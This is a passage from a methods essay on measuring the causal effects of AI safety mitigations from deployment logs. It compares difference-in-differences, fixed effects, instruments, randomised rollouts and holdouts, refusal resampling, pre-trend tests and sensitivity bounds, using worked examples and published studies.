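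Adjusting for poverty, income and other county traits reduces the earlier gap to 3.5, and the same 5% then produces a bias of only 0.2. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 2.1 with a standard error of 2.2, so the true effect could easily be zero. This estimate is less precise than the original but much less sensitive to feedback.

### Choosing between unrecorded traits and feedback

According to *When Should We Use Unit Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference* (Imai and Kim, 2019), fixed effects adjust for lasting traits that nobody recorded, but in exchange the analyst has to assume that past outcomes don't affect the current treatment and that past treatments don't directly affect the current outcome. Safety mitigations could easily break the second assumption too. If a filter drives some abusers off the platform for good, harm stays lower even after the company switches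 the filter off.

The main alternative to fixed effects comes from epidemiology, which often studies treatments that doctors adjust according to how the patient is doing. It compares different units in the same period that have the same recorded history of outcomes and treatments. This allows for past harm influencing the mitigation and past mitigation influencing harm. But the analyst has to assume that no unrecorded lasting trait affects both the mitigation and harm, an assumption fixed effects were meant to avoid.

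*Fixed Effects for Causal Inference* (Imai and Kim, 2017) describes two experiments in which a lottery decides who gets the treatment. The data suit fixed effects if the odds depend only on lasting traits and earlier treatment, but not if the odds depend on earlier outcomes.

Suppose 100 regions each normally have a harm rate of 20, but last month, by chance, the rate was 30 in half of them and 10 in the other half. The company chooses which regions get a filter by lottery, with better odds for the worse regions. It turns on the filter in 40 of the regions at 30 and 10 of the regions at 10. The filter lowers the harm rate by 3, and the chance variation disappears by the next month.

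| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50 regions with the filter | 26 | 17 |
| 50 regions without it | 14 | 20 |

Difference-in-differences gives (17 − 26) − (20 − 14) = −15, five times the true effect, even though every decision was made by lottery. Marx and colleagues prove more generally that randomising on past outcomes doesn't guarantee parallel trends. The analyst can get the right answer by comparing regions that had the same rate last month. Among regions that were at 30, those with the filter are now at 17 and those without it are at 20, a difference of −3. The figures are the same for regions that were at 10.

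### Adjusting for past harm

An analyst can make such comparisons with a regression that includes each unit's earlier harm rate. It relies on an assumption called ignorability: among units with the same earlier harm, those that got the mitigation and those that didn't would have had the same later harm without it. Let *r* be the amount by which one extra point of earlier harm raises expected later harm in the comparison group. The two estimates differ only in how much of the earlier gap they subtract:

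adjusted estimate = (gap after) − *r*·(gap before)

difference-in-differences = (gap after) − (gap before)

In the lottery example, the gap is 12 before and −3 after. Earlier harm was pure chance, so *r* is 0 and the adjusted estimate is −3. In the two-segment example, the gap is 30 before and 18 after. If *r* were 0.8, the adjusted estimate would be 18 − 24 = −6, compared with −12 from difference-in-differences. If free accounts are permanently worse, −12 is correct, and the adjusted estimate is wrong because it treats part of a lasting gap as temporary.

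Ding and Li prove in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* that two conditions determine which of the two estimates is larger. In the comparison group, one extra point of earlier harm must predict less than one extra point of later harm. Before the launch, the share of units above any given level of harm must also have been larger in the treated group than in the comparison group. If that share was smaller in the treated group at every level, the order of the estimates reverses. An analyst can check both conditions in the logs.

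When a company starts with its worst units, difference-in-differences always shows a larger reduction in harm, or a smaller increase, than the adjusted estimate. If ignorability is correct, difference-in-differences exaggerates the benefit, and if parallel trends is correct, the adjusted estimate understates it. The true effect therefore lies between the two estimates as long as either assumption holds. If the units differ in lasting ways that nobody recorded and the company also reacted to a bad month, neither assumption holds, and the true effect may lie outside that range.

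How useful the range is depends on the data. Ding and Li reanalysed a well-known study of a 1992 minimum-wage increase in New Jersey. Difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 2.4 full-time jobs added per fast-food restaurant, but two versions of the adjustment give 0.3 and 0.9, because restaurants' earlier staffing predicted only 29% to 48% of their later differences. The choice of method hardly mattered in a study of German districts that received aid after the 2002 Elbe flood. Earlier vote shares carried over almost one for one, and all the estimates of the Social Democrats' gain came to about 7.1 percentage points. Ding and Li recommend reporting both estimates, which takes little extra work and would alert readers of a safety report to the problem.

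### Using earlier mitigation status as an instrument

Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond proposed a method in 1991 that allows for lasting traits and feedback together. It starts from first differences, which remove a_i but leave the change in shocks, u_it − u_is, where *s* is the period before *t*. Feedback is a problem here because the earlier shock u_is may have influenced the later status D_it. The analyst therefore needs an instrument, a variable that predicts the change in mitigation status but is unrelated to the change in shocks. Under sequential exogeneity, the unit's earlier status D_is qualifies, as does its status in any period before that. In the simplest version, with covariances taken across units,

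b = Cov(D_is, Y_it − Y_is) / Cov(D_is, D_it − D_is)

This formula is undefined when a company launches a mitigation for the first time. No unit had the mitigation before the launch, so D_is is 0 everywhere, both covariances are 0, and the formula gives 0/0. Bonhomme notes that such methods are useless in two- and three-period designs where the treatment stays on.

In a staggered rollout, D_is varies once some units have started using the mitigation. But the units with D_is = 1 keep the mitigation, so the formula uses them as the comparison group for units that didn't have it yet. This is the forbidden comparison again, and it gives the right answer only if the mitigation's effect stays constant.

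The method suits mitigations that switch on and off. Age prediction in ChatGPT switches on and off for individual accounts, and it draws on what users talk about, so a user's conversations can affect whether the account's status is later on or off. Sequential exogeneity still requires that an account's status not respond to shocks in the same period. In monthly data, a conversation on the 5th that changes the account's status on the 10th would violate this.

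The method has other weaknesses even with suitable data. If earlier status poorly predicts which units will change, the estimates become unstable. The number of possible instruments also grows quickly, from 6 with four periods to 66 with twelve, and using too many of them brings back some of the bias. Analysts often add last period's outcome to the regression, but Marx and colleagues show that the treatment coefficient can then have the wrong sign even if the treatment has the same effect on every unit. Bonhomme also recounts Gary Chamberlain's proof that with two periods, feedback, a common trend and effects that differ between units, no method can recover the average effect, even for the units whose status changed.

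Marx and colleagues propose an alternative that can work for mitigations that stay on. It uses only units not previously treated, with their past outcomes, rather than their past treatment, as instruments. They assume that untreated outcomes depend on the previous outcome in a fixed way, on lasting traits and on unpredictable shocks. They also assume that, among units treated for the first time and with the same starting outcome, the size of the effect is unrelated to those traits and to past shocks. The method requires at least three periods before the launch and, in practice, many units, so it may be feasible for accounts or business customers but not for a dozen countries.

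### Rollouts that follow a calendar

Defenders of difference-in-differences can reply that many rollout dates have nothing to do with recent harm. Lawyers may need until June to review a feature for one region, or the engineers may deploy to data centres in a fixed order. If such reasons are unrelated to the causes of earlier harm, shocks no longer have to persist in full. Ghanem and colleagues show that it is enough if the reasons don't predict the change in shocks:

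E[u_i2 − u_i1 | reasons] = 0

Change.org's delay in Australia seems to fit, since employees attributed it to internal logistics. The EU delay for ChatGPT's age prediction may also fit, since OpenAI attributed it to regional requirements.

A company's own analysts can check release records instead of relying on a public explanation. The records can show when the company set the date, who proposed it, which incident reports they cited and whether anyone later moved a region forward. If the company fixed a June launch in January and kept to it, the launch can't have been a response to harm in May. A spike in January may have prompted the decision, but if the spike had faded by May, an estimate that uses May as its baseline avoids most of the bias. Imputation would bring some of it back because it uses all the earlier months, including January. In the invented case, a longer baseline helped instead,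 so an analyst needs to know the date of the decision before choosing a method.

A rollout date set by law can still depend on harm, because lawmakers and regulators react to harm too. National laws determined where X would geoblock Grok's undressing images, but X introduced the geoblock during a wave of abuse, so the timing was a response to harm even if the choice of countries was not. Dates set by an engineering schedule have a different weakness, because a new model and a new filter often reach a region on the same day. The records will then show that the date was not a response to harm, but they won't help separate the filter's effect from the model's.

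Sometimes the records contain the exact rule, such as giving the filter to every region that averaged more than 25 over two months. Ghanem and colleagues advise analysts who know the full rule to use it directly instead of relying on difference-in-differences. Under a strict cut-off, every region above 25 has the filter, so the analyst can't compare regions with and without it that had equal past harm. They can instead compare regions just above 25 with regions just below it, which probably differ by little more than chance. This comparison requires a good number of regions near the cut-off, and it gives the filter's effect only there, not in the regions where harm was worst.

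## The case for randomised variation

Regions just above and just below a cut-off get or miss a filter almost by chance. A company can also randomise the whole rollout by drawing lots for the order in which regions get the filter. If Brazil goes first, the company then knows that this was because of the draw and had nothing to do with Brazil's laws, last month's misuse campaign or next month's election.

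Random assignment is the safest way to deal with hidden confounders, because nobody has to name them, measure them or assume that they stay constant. Fixed effects are still useful, because random assignment makes groups equal only on average over many draws. A company gets only one draw, so its groups may differ by chance.

### Drawing lots for the order

Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. All units start without the treatment, get it at different dates in random order, and have it by the end. Lee and Li (2026) explain in *Fixed-Effects Models for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Cluster Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Trials* that, without random order, their fixed effects regression requires parallel trends and an effect size unrelated to a unit's start date. Random order satisfies both assumptions because the company can no longer choose to start where harm is about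 to rise or where the filter works best.

Suppose four regions have harm rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a filter lowers each rate by 3. The company draws two regions to go first, and nothing else changes. There are six possible draws:

| Regions with the filter | After-only comparison | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | −23 | −3 |
| 10 and 30 | −13 | −3 |
| 10 and 40 | −3 | −3 |
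| 20 and 30 | −3 | −3 |
| 20 and 40 | +7 | −3 |
| 30 and 40 | +17 | −3 |

The after-only estimates average −3, so the lottery has removed the bias. But a company that draws its two worst regions will get an estimate of +17. Fixed effects subtract the existing gap between those regions and the others.

Fixed effects and difference-in-differences can't remove chance shocks that hit individual regions after the baseline period. Suppose a misuse campaign adds 8 to one region's rate in the launch month. Difference-in-differences then estimates the filter's effect as +1 if that region has the filter and −7 if it doesn't. Under random assignment the estimates average to the true effect, although each one is wrong. These errors tend to shrink with more regions.

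Fixed effects also help protect against bias if the lottery breaks down. In one of Lee and Li's simulations, with only six units and no randomisation, the treated units differed from the others in lasting ways. A random effects model was badly biased, but a fixed effects model was not. Fixed effects would therefore help if a company's lawyers overruled the lottery because of a region's long-standing laws, but not if managers moved a region forward after a bad week.

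In the earlier two-region example, choosing the order by coin toss would not have fixed the two-way regression's weights, because the filter's effect grew with time since launch. The weights are less of a problem if the effect depends only on the calendar month. Lee and Li show that the regression then weights each month by π(1 − π), where π is the share of units that have the filter. If four regions get the filter one per month from month 2, the weights for months 1 to 5 are 0, 3/16, 4/16, 3/16 and 0. These weights give a reasonable average, although they leave out month 5, when every region has the filter.

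Lee and Li reanalysed a trial of this kind from China, where a campaign to encourage HIV testing among men who have sex with men reached eight cities in random order, at three-month intervals. The estimates were mostly positive, but their confidence intervals generally included zero. The trial had 1,381 participants but randomised only eight cities, and a company that randomises countries could get similarly imprecise estimates.

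### Random holdout groups

Instead of randomising regions, a company can launch a filter everywhere but leave it off for, say, 2% of accounts, chosen at random. These holdout accounts are in the same countries as the rest, use the same model and are exposed to the same misuse campaigns. Their harm rate therefore estimates what the rate would have been for the other accounts without the filter, for as long as the company keeps the holdout.

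Randomisation also settles the earlier dispute over *r*, the share of the initial gap to subtract (difference-in-differences sets *r* to 1). In a random holdout, the initial gap is zero on average, so any fixed *r* gives the right answer on average, and the analyst can choose the most precise one. If the variance of harm is the same in both periods, the variance of an account's change in harm is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of its later harm, where ρ is the correlation between its earlier and later harm. Subtracting the full gap therefore reduces noise only if ρ is above one half. For single accounts and rare harms, ρ is probably lower, and subtracting a fraction of the gap would give a more precise estimate.

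Even with randomisation, accounts can influence one another and people can leave the platform. If the filter drives some abusers away, the accounts still active in the two groups are no longer comparable, so the analyst has to include every account originally assigned to each group, even those that left.

### Switching a mitigation on and off

A company with few regions can switch the filter on and off in each region at random times, so that each serves as its own comparison. The random timing makes it unlikely that the filter is on mainly in bad months. However, the filter's effect may persist after the company switches it off, because some blocked users may stay away for weeks and others may come back with a new way around the filter.

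Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard (2021), in *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects*, show that such carryover biases fixed effects even in a proper experiment. Let β₀ be the filter's effect on harm in the same month and β₁ its effect on harm in the following month. Write D̃_it for a region's filter status minus its own average status, and let *s* be the month before *t*. If harm without the filter is constant in each region, then with many regions the unit fixed effects estimate approaches

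β₀ + β₁ · Σ_t Cov(D̃_it, D̃_is) / Σ_t Var(D̃_it)

The second term is the bias. Its sign depends on how often the schedule puts one month with the filter right after another.

Suppose β₀ is −4 and β₁ is −2, so that a filter left on permanently reduces harm by 6. Over four months, the formula gives:

| Schedule | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Half the regions on, on, off, off; the others the reverse | −4.5 |
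| Half the regions on, off, on, off; the others the reverse | −2.5 |
| A new coin toss in every region each month | −3.5 |

None of these estimates equals the immediate effect of −4, and all of them understate the permanent effect of −6. Adding a constant for each month makes no difference here. Even with the coin toss, some bias remains because subtracting a region's average makes each month's value depend on the region's other months, but this part of the bias shrinks as the panel gets longer.

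Bojinov and colleagues propose comparing whole histories instead. To estimate the effect of two months with the filter, the analyst compares regions that had it for two months in a row with regions that went without it for two, and weights each region by the inverse of the probability of its history. This estimate is unbiased whatever the carryover, provided that both histories could have occurred. The alternating schedule fails that condition because no region ever has the filter for two months in a row. Longer histories make the estimate noisier because fewer regions have them. If a coin toss decides each region's assignment each month, only one region in 64, on average, will have the filter for a given six months in a row.

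They applied this to a laboratory game that 110 people played for 20 rounds, with randomly varied payoffs. Payoffs weighted toward the later part of a round raised cooperation early in that round by 28.5 percentage points. They also seem to have raised early cooperation two rounds later by 13.4 points (p = 0.01), but the estimates for one and three rounds later were not clearly different from zero. This suggests that carryover may occur even when every assignment is random. Switching seems best suited to mitigations whose effects end quickly, so it seems poorly suited to an age restriction that changes who uses the product.

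### Refusals that happen by chance

Some randomness is already in the logs. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this to estimate how a refusal affects continued use, measured by whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply. (The outcome is not harm, although an analyst could study harm in later turns in a similar way.)

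The data are 354,127 English conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They cover 15 models in 19 cells, where a cell is one model in one set of conversations. Kireyev kept only first messages whose automated moderation score showed some sign of risk, and had an AI model label whether each first reply was a refusal. Each prompt also has an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content.

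For each conversation, one prediction model estimates *e*, the chance of a refusal given the prompt, and another estimates *m*, the chance that the user would continue after an answer. With Y equal to 1 if the user did continue, and *n* refused conversations, the main estimate is

(1/n) · [ Σ over refused (Y − m) − Σ over answered (e/(1 − e))·(Y − m) ]

The first sum compares what refused users did with what they were predicted to do if they had got an answer. The second corrects that prediction, giving the most weight to answered prompts that the chatbot would usually have refused. For example, one request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and answered once. After one of the refusals, the user left. The predicted chance of that user continuing after an answer was 29%, so the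 conversation adds −0.29 to the first sum.

Thirteen cells had enough data for a precise estimate:

| Model and conversations | Change in continued use, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), WildChat risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), WildChat risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), WildChat risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
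| GPT-4o, WildChat general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, WildChat risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o, WildChat risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, WildChat general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, WildChat risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b without safety tuning, LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
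| GPT-3.5 Turbo, WildChat risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven cells a refusal clearly reduced continued use, by about 3 to 17 points, and in six there was no clear effect. Adjusting for the prompt changed some estimates a lot. For Koala-13b, it reduced the gap between refused and answered users from 21 points to 3, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model replies. The two rows for GPT-4o differ even though they come from the same version of the model, so the effect of a refusal depends partly on who the users are. The models are also old and the platforms attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products.

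Continued use after a refusal isn't always a good outcome. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo cell, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again and often produce the content it had just refused. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeated the request or pushed harder for it. The estimate fell to +1.9 when Kireyev restricted the comparison to refused and answered prompts from different users.

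The comparison is very close to a lottery for word-for-word duplicate prompts, but the main estimate uses all the risky prompts and relies on the embedding and the moderation score to make them comparable. If the chatbot reacts to a jailbreak phrase that neither captures, and people who use such phrases are also more persistent, the estimate is biased. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 cells, a hidden confounder would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal within matched pairs before the matched result lost statistical significance. Only four of those six are among the seven clear results, so the other three, for Vicuna-13b, the January 2024 GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on risky prompts, are less secure. Vicuna-13b's result also lost significance when a different AI model labelled the refusals.

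### Resampling the model

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, avoid having to measure the prompt at all. The analyst sends the logged prompt to the same model again and records whether the new reply, which no user sees, is a refusal. Only conversations where the shown and unshown replies differ are useful. If the model refuses this prompt with probability *q*, then

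probability of showing a refusal and resampling an answer = q(1 − q)

probability of showing an answer and resampling a refusal = (1 − q)q

The two orders are equally likely, so which reply the user saw in these conversations was a fair coin toss. The effect of a refusal is the average outcome in the first group minus the average in the second. Hidden user traits, or a jailbreak phrase that no embedding captures, can change *q* without making one order more likely than the other.

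If some other process chose the alternative reply, the two orders may not be equally likely, so the analyst needs weights. Athey and colleagues obtain them by resampling until they have drawn the kind of reply the user saw *r* times. The number of draws divided by *r* is an unbiased estimate of the inverse probability of that kind of reply. They suggest that an *r* of five to ten is enough in practice, after dropping prompts with *q* close to 0 or 1.

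The new draws must use the same model version, full prompt and sampling settings as the original conversation. As a simple check, among prompts that the model refuses in 30% of the new draws, about 30% of the original replies should also be refusals. A company can run this check on its own archived models, but outsiders depend on the provider to keep old versions available.

Neither Kireyev's method nor this one is much use for requests that a model always refuses, where *q* is 1 and q(1 − q) is zero. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, often so predictably that Kireyev couldn't get a precise estimate. Refusals that depend on chance are mostly in borderline cases, but a safety team may care most about the clear ones.

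### One refusal and a refusal policy

Even with a perfect estimate of the effect of one refusal, a company would not know what happens when it makes refusals more common across a region. In Kireyev's data, refused and answered users face the same model with the same tendency to refuse. A stricter policy changes that tendency, and people may respond by no longer asking, sharing workarounds or moving to another service. Comparing two users of an unchanged model does not capture these responses.

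In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) similarly distinguish a single message from a conversational policy, meaning the rules that determine the chatbot's reply at each point. They imagine a study that assigns people at random to a rude chatbot. A therapist in the study soon calms the conversation down, while an internet troll escalates it. Random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned the rude chatbot, but not the effect of the rudeness each person met, because each person helped to produce that rudeness. In the same way, a company that randomises a stricter refusal policy learns the effect of the policy, but it can't treat a difference between people who met many refusals and people who met few as causal.

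A decision about a regional rollout depends on the effect of the policy. Kireyev agrees that an experiment is better for estimating effects on the whole population when a company can run one, and offers *RAW* for cases where it can't.

### What stands in the way of experiments

The most serious objection is that withholding a mitigation may expose people to harm. We can put a rough number on this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from p₀ to p₁, at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

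7.84 · (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)²

conversations. For a fall from 20 to 17 per 100,000, that is 3.2 million. The filter would have prevented 3 harmful events per 100,000 of them, or about 97 in the group without it. If the harm is ten times rarer and the filter again prevents 15% of it, the experiment needs 32 million conversations, but the number of preventable events is still 97. For a filter that halves the harm, it is about 24. A company might accept this for mildly offensive images, and surely not for encouragement of suicide. These figures also assume that harmful events are independent. When a few users cause much of the harm, as on X, the experiment has to be larger.

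A random rollout order is easier to defend than a holdout. If the company can't launch everywhere at once, some regions have to wait anyway, and randomising only determines which ones. However, the company then can't choose to start where harm is worst, which may be a real loss.

Other obstacles are practical. OpenAI can't go back and launch age prediction in a random order. Companies that build products on another firm's model can't change its refusal policy, and switching to a different model would also change the product's abilities, style and speed. Some laws apply to every user in a country from the same day. X could hardly have let a random tenth of users keep making undressing images where these are illegal. It could have randomised the restriction elsewhere, but the effect might be different there. In all these cases, the company has to rely on observational methods.

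### Checking observational methods against experiments

A platform that has run experiments can use them to check how far to trust its observational methods. *Close Enough?* (2022) uses 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook to test how accurately two methods recover the experimental effects from the data that ad platforms typically log. Stratified propensity score matching groups users by their estimated chance of seeing an ad, then compares, within each group, those who saw it with those who didn't. Double machine learning uses flexible models to predict both who sees the ad and what they do afterward, much like Kireyev's main estimate. The data include over 5,000 features of each user, more than most advertisers can get.

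Both methods rely on recorded traits to make users comparable. Neither removes the influence of lasting traits by comparing a user with their own past, so the study doesn't test fixed effects or difference-in-differences. The job-training data do test difference-in-differences, which gave twice the experimental estimate, but workers' earnings in the 1970s are a poor guide to misuse of chatbots. A company that has randomised a few of its mitigations could test difference-in-differences on misuse of its own chatbot. It would use the method to estimate the effect of the same mitigation in regions where managers chose when to introduce it, then compare the result with the experiment's.

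## Whether trends would have been parallel

Deployment logs can't confirm parallel trends, and most companies have no experiment to check against, so they rely on indirect evidence. Analysts who accept comparing each unit with itself usually point to the months before the launch. If harm moved in parallel then, they expect it would have continued to do so without the mitigation. Critics reply that a few noisy months can hide a serious divergence, and that something new can happen after the launch.

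### The event-study plot

Suppose the company in the two-segment example finds three more months of logs from before the filter, so that its earlier figures of 40 and 10 now belong to month 4:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 (filter on in A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 38 | 42 | 41 | 40 | 26 |
| Segment B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Gap between A and B | 27 | 32 | 31 | 30 | 18 |
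| Gap minus the gap in month 4 | −3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −12 |

The last row contains the event-study coefficients, which an event-study plot shows in time order with their confidence intervals. The coefficient for month 5 is the difference-in-differences estimate of −12. The coefficients for months 1 to 3 come from the same calculation, but no segment had the filter then, so under parallel trends they should differ from zero only by chance.

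A pre-trend test checks whether the trends were parallel before the mitigation. In the usual version, a design fails if any single earlier coefficient is statistically significant. A joint test checks whether all the earlier coefficients could be zero at once. If each coefficient has a standard error of 3, it must be about 6 away from zero to be significant. None of the company's earlier coefficients is that large, so it passes the usual test, and its estimate of −12 is clearly significant.

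How directly the months before the launch test the parallel trends assumption depends on which periods the assumption covers. According to *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020), non-zero coefficients in those months are direct evidence against parallel trends in every period, which imputation requires. Callaway and Sant'Anna's version starts from the last month before the launch, so an earlier divergence makes it less believable but doesn't contradict it.

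### Divergences that the test misses

Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, examined how well these tests work in practice. Of 70 papers with an event-study plot in three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018, twelve met the conditions for a reanalysis, such as public data. None of the twelve discussed how large a divergence its data could rule out.

For each paper, Roth kept the original number of periods and amount of noise, and added a divergence that grows by the same amount every period. The slope was just steep enough for the pre-trend test to catch it 50% or 80% of the time. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true effect 5% of the time. For the average effect after the launch, the intervals missed it this often:

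| Divergence | Lowest of 12 papers | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Caught by the test half the time | 9% | 45% | 76% |
| Caught by the test 80% of the time | 14% | 80% | 98% |

A simple case shows why the test is weak. Suppose there is one coefficient before the launch and one after it, both equally precise, and the mitigation does nothing. A steady divergence shifts the two coefficients by the same distance in opposite directions, so the company is as likely to mistake it for an effect after the launch as to detect it before. If the test detects the divergence half the time, the company will also find a significant false effect half the time.

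A longer record helps when the trends diverge steadily. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, argues that ten extra periods are reassuring mainly because a difference in trends would have had much more time to appear. But Roth notes that old data add little if only recent events determine who gets the treatment. The results also cover only straight-line divergences. A jailbreak that spreads by word of mouth could cause an accelerating divergence, which is harder to detect because it is small before the launch and large after it. Published papers may also have unusually weak tests, since papers that fail them are less likely to be published.

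Perfectly parallel trends before the launch don't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel without the mitigation. Roth notes in lecture slides that trends can still diverge if another policy starts at the same time as the launch or a later recession affects the groups differently.

### Keeping only the designs that pass

Selecting designs by their pre-trend test can make the remaining error worse. Suppose the filter does nothing, and the gap between the segments is shrinking by 4 a month, from 34 to 30 to 26. The coefficients should be +4 before the launch and −4 after it. Now suppose chance adds 3 to the gap in the middle month, which is the baseline for both:

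before: 34 − 33 = +1

after: 26 − 33 = −7

The earlier coefficient now looks harmless, so the company is more likely to pass the test, but the false effect has grown from −4 to −7. When the trends really do diverge, cases like this are overrepresented among those that pass.

Roth proves that passing a pre-trend test makes the average bias worse whenever the divergence keeps going in one direction and all periods are equally noisy. In simulations where the test had a 50% chance of detecting the divergence, passing increased the bias in the first period's effect in nine of the twelve papers, and more than doubled it in one. For the average effect over all later periods, the bias grew in ten papers, by up to 48%. If trends are parallel, passing the test does not add bias.

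Testing could still reduce the average error across many rollouts, because it removes some bad designs. Suppose half of a company's rollouts have a divergence, the test catches half of those, and it wrongly rejects 5% of the others. Of the rollouts that pass, the share with a divergence is

(0.5 · 0.5) / (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.95) ≈ 0.34

If the average bias is 30% larger in diverging rollouts that pass the test than in all diverging rollouts, the average bias across all passing rollouts is 0.34 · 1.3 ≈ 0.45 times that of a diverging rollout. Without the test it would be 0.5 times, so rejecting more than a quarter of the company's rollouts removes only a tenth of the bias.

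Borusyak and colleagues avoid some of this distortion by running the pre-trend test as a separate regression on only the cells without the mitigation, and then estimating the effect by imputation. If shocks have equal variance and are uncorrelated over time, passing this test doesn't distort the estimate further. Any divergence that the test missed still biases the estimate.

### Bounds on the divergence

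A company that fails the test may still want to learn from its rollout. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) makes this point for cases where the violation of parallel trends seems small. The analyst can ask how far from parallel the trends would have to be to change the conclusion.

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, turn this question into a calculation. They write each event-study coefficient as

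coefficient_t = effect_t + δ_t

where δ_t is the difference in trends that would have appeared without the mitigation, counted from the last month before the launch. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Before the launch the effect is zero, so the earlier coefficients measure δ_t directly, apart from noise.
2. Find the largest change in δ_t between two consecutive earlier months.
3. Choose a limit M̄ and assume that after the launch δ_t never changes by more than M̄ times that amount in one month.
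4. Subtract every value of δ_t that this allows from the estimate, which gives a range of possible effects.
5. Widen the range to allow for sampling error.

In the five-month example, the largest earlier change is 5, when the gap rose from 27 to 32. Ignoring sampling error, the effect in month 5 is −12 minus a bias of at most 5·M̄ in either direction:

| Limit M̄ | Possible bias | Possible effect of the filter |
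|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 0 | −12 |
| 1 | −5 to +5 | −17 to −7 |
| 2 | −10 to +10 | −22 to −2 |
| 3 | −15 to +15 | −27 to +3 |

The range first includes zero at M̄ = 12/5 = 2.4, the breakdown value. The filter could have had no effect only if the trends diverged after the launch by at least 2.4 times the largest divergence before it. Rambachan and Roth suggest 1 as a natural benchmark for M̄ when there are about as many periods before the launch as after it.

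Sampling error weakens this considerably. With a standard error of 3, the range widens by roughly 1.96 · 3 ≈ 6 at each end, and it then includes zero at about 1.2. This calculation still treats the 5 as exact, although a change of that size could be mostly noise. Rambachan and Roth's procedure accounts for the noise in all the coefficients together. It keeps the candidate values for the effect that would fit the logs reasonably well under some permitted divergence.

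The range also widens with time, because δ_t can drift further each month. In the earlier two-month version of the example, the estimate for the filter's second month was 12 − 30 = −18. The bias could be twice as large by then as in the first month, so the range reaches zero at 18/10 = 1.8. The second-month estimate is therefore less secure than the first-month one, even though it is larger.

Limits on the size of a monthly change suit sudden, unrelated events. If the company is more worried about a slow trend, Rambachan and Roth offer a limit on how quickly the trend's slope can change. The gap was falling by 1 a month just before the launch. Continuing that line gives a bias of −1 and an effect of −11. But the slope had changed by 6 earlier in the record, from a rise of 5 to a fall of 1. If it could change again by up to 6 in either direction, the bias is between −7 and +5 and the effect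 is between −17 and −5.

Knowledge of the product can narrow the range. Suppose a safer model reached free accounts in month 5 while business accounts kept the old one. Even without the filter, harm would then have fallen further in A than in B, so the bias is negative. With M̄ = 1, the effect is then between −12 and −7.

The analyst still has to choose M̄ by judgement, and the calculation assumes that the earlier months are a guide to the later ones. In the earlier example of regions chosen after two bad months, the gap hadn't moved before the launch, so every value of M̄ gives exactly −11, although the true effect was −3. For staggered rollouts, Liu (2025) warns in *Cohort-Anchored Robust Inference for Event-Study with Staggered Adoption* that pooled coefficients come from a changing mix of start dates, so the analyst may use one group's earlier trend to limit another group's later bias.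 Liu instead applies the bounds to each start date separately.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, object that these bounds assume a link between earlier and later divergences without justifying it. If two groups moved very differently before the launch, they probably respond to different forces, so the size of the earlier divergence is a poor guide to the later one. Mikhaeil and Harshaw propose that the analyst set an acceptable level of divergence in advance and estimate an effect only if the divergence before the launch stays below it. When it does, the method assumes that the later divergence is no worse than the earlier one. Its confidence intervals remain valid after the test, which answers one of Roth's criticisms.

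Mikhaeil and Harshaw illustrate this with a pilot scheme in Vietnam that abolished elected district councils in some provinces. The earlier trends passed the test for educational and cultural programmes and for tap water, and both intervals included zero. For agricultural centres the earlier trends differed so much that the paper reports no estimate. In the two-segment example, a company that set the level at 6 would report roughly the row for M̄ = 1, ignoring sampling error, and one that set it at 4 would report nothing. The level is as much a judgement as M̄, but a company that fixes it before looking at the results can't adjust it to keep an estimate it likes.

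### What happened to 49 published studies

*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2023) applied these checks to published research. Chiu and colleagues started with 102 articles, published between 2017 and 2023 in three leading political science journals, that drew causal conclusions from panel data with an on-or-off treatment. Of these, 64 used a two-way fixed effects regression, and they could reproduce the main result of 49 of those.

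They re-estimated each effect by imputation and tested the pre-treatment trends. For the 42 studies with at least three periods before treatment, they also calculated a version of Rambachan and Roth's bounds. In this version, M̄ = 0 means that the divergence in the last period before treatment continues unchanged, so the analyst subtracts it from the estimate.

| Method | Studies with a significant effect |
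|---|---|
| Original two-way regression | 48 of 49 |
| Imputation | 37 of 49 |
| Bounds with M̄ = 0 | 21 of 42 |
| Bounds with M̄ = 0.5 | 8 of 42 |

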